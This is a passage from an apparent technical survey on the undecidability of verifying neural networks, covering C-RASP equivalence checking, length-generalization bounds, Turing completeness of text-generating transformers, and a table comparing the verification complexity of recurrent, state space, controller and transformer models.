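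In one experiment, the tool searched for smaller programs equivalent to given ones. With a 300-second limit, it found one and proved it equivalent on strings of every length for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. The proofs took 10 to 91 seconds per language. This is good evidence that useful tools are possible despite undecidability, but the proofs are about short programs. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers, so they can't yet be used to verify a trained one.

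Undecidability also limits what we can guarantee about training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to single out the right C-RASP program among all programs of a given size. If one could, we could decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length.

### Transformers that generate text

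A transformer has no loop of its own, but a chatbot creates one by adding each word it generates to the text it reads next. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved that transformers with positional encodings can simulate Turing machines. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proved this for softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and use the relative positions of letters.

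For such a system, even a question about a single input can be undecidable, because the system may generate text forever without accepting or rejecting the input.

### Where the undecidability comes from

The table compares the models as classifiers or controllers, without chain of thought. "Unary" and "binary" refer to how the limit on length or steps is written. The entry for recurrent networks under bounded length assumes real-valued inputs, and the one for controllers assumes the trivial plant. The finite-precision entries for recurrent networks and state space models assume that the number of bits is constant or written in unary.

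| Model | Exact arithmetic, any length | Bounded length | Finite precision | What makes it undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent ReLU network | undecidable | NP-complete (unary) | PSPACE-complete | a hidden state with unlimited precision |
| Feed-forward controller in a loop | undecidable | NP-complete (unary), NEXP-complete (binary) | decidable | the loop through the plant, with numbers of any size |
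| State space model | undecidable | NP-complete (unary), in NEXP (binary) | PSPACE-complete if diagonal, in PSPACE if time-invariant | running totals that can grow without limit |
| Transformer with averaging attention | undecidable | NP-complete (unary), NEXP-complete (binary) | decidable, in NEXP if position codes repeat | exact averages or position codes over strings of any length |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | in NP (unary), in NEXP (binary) | EXPSPACE-complete | nothing, since only finitely many vectors can occur |
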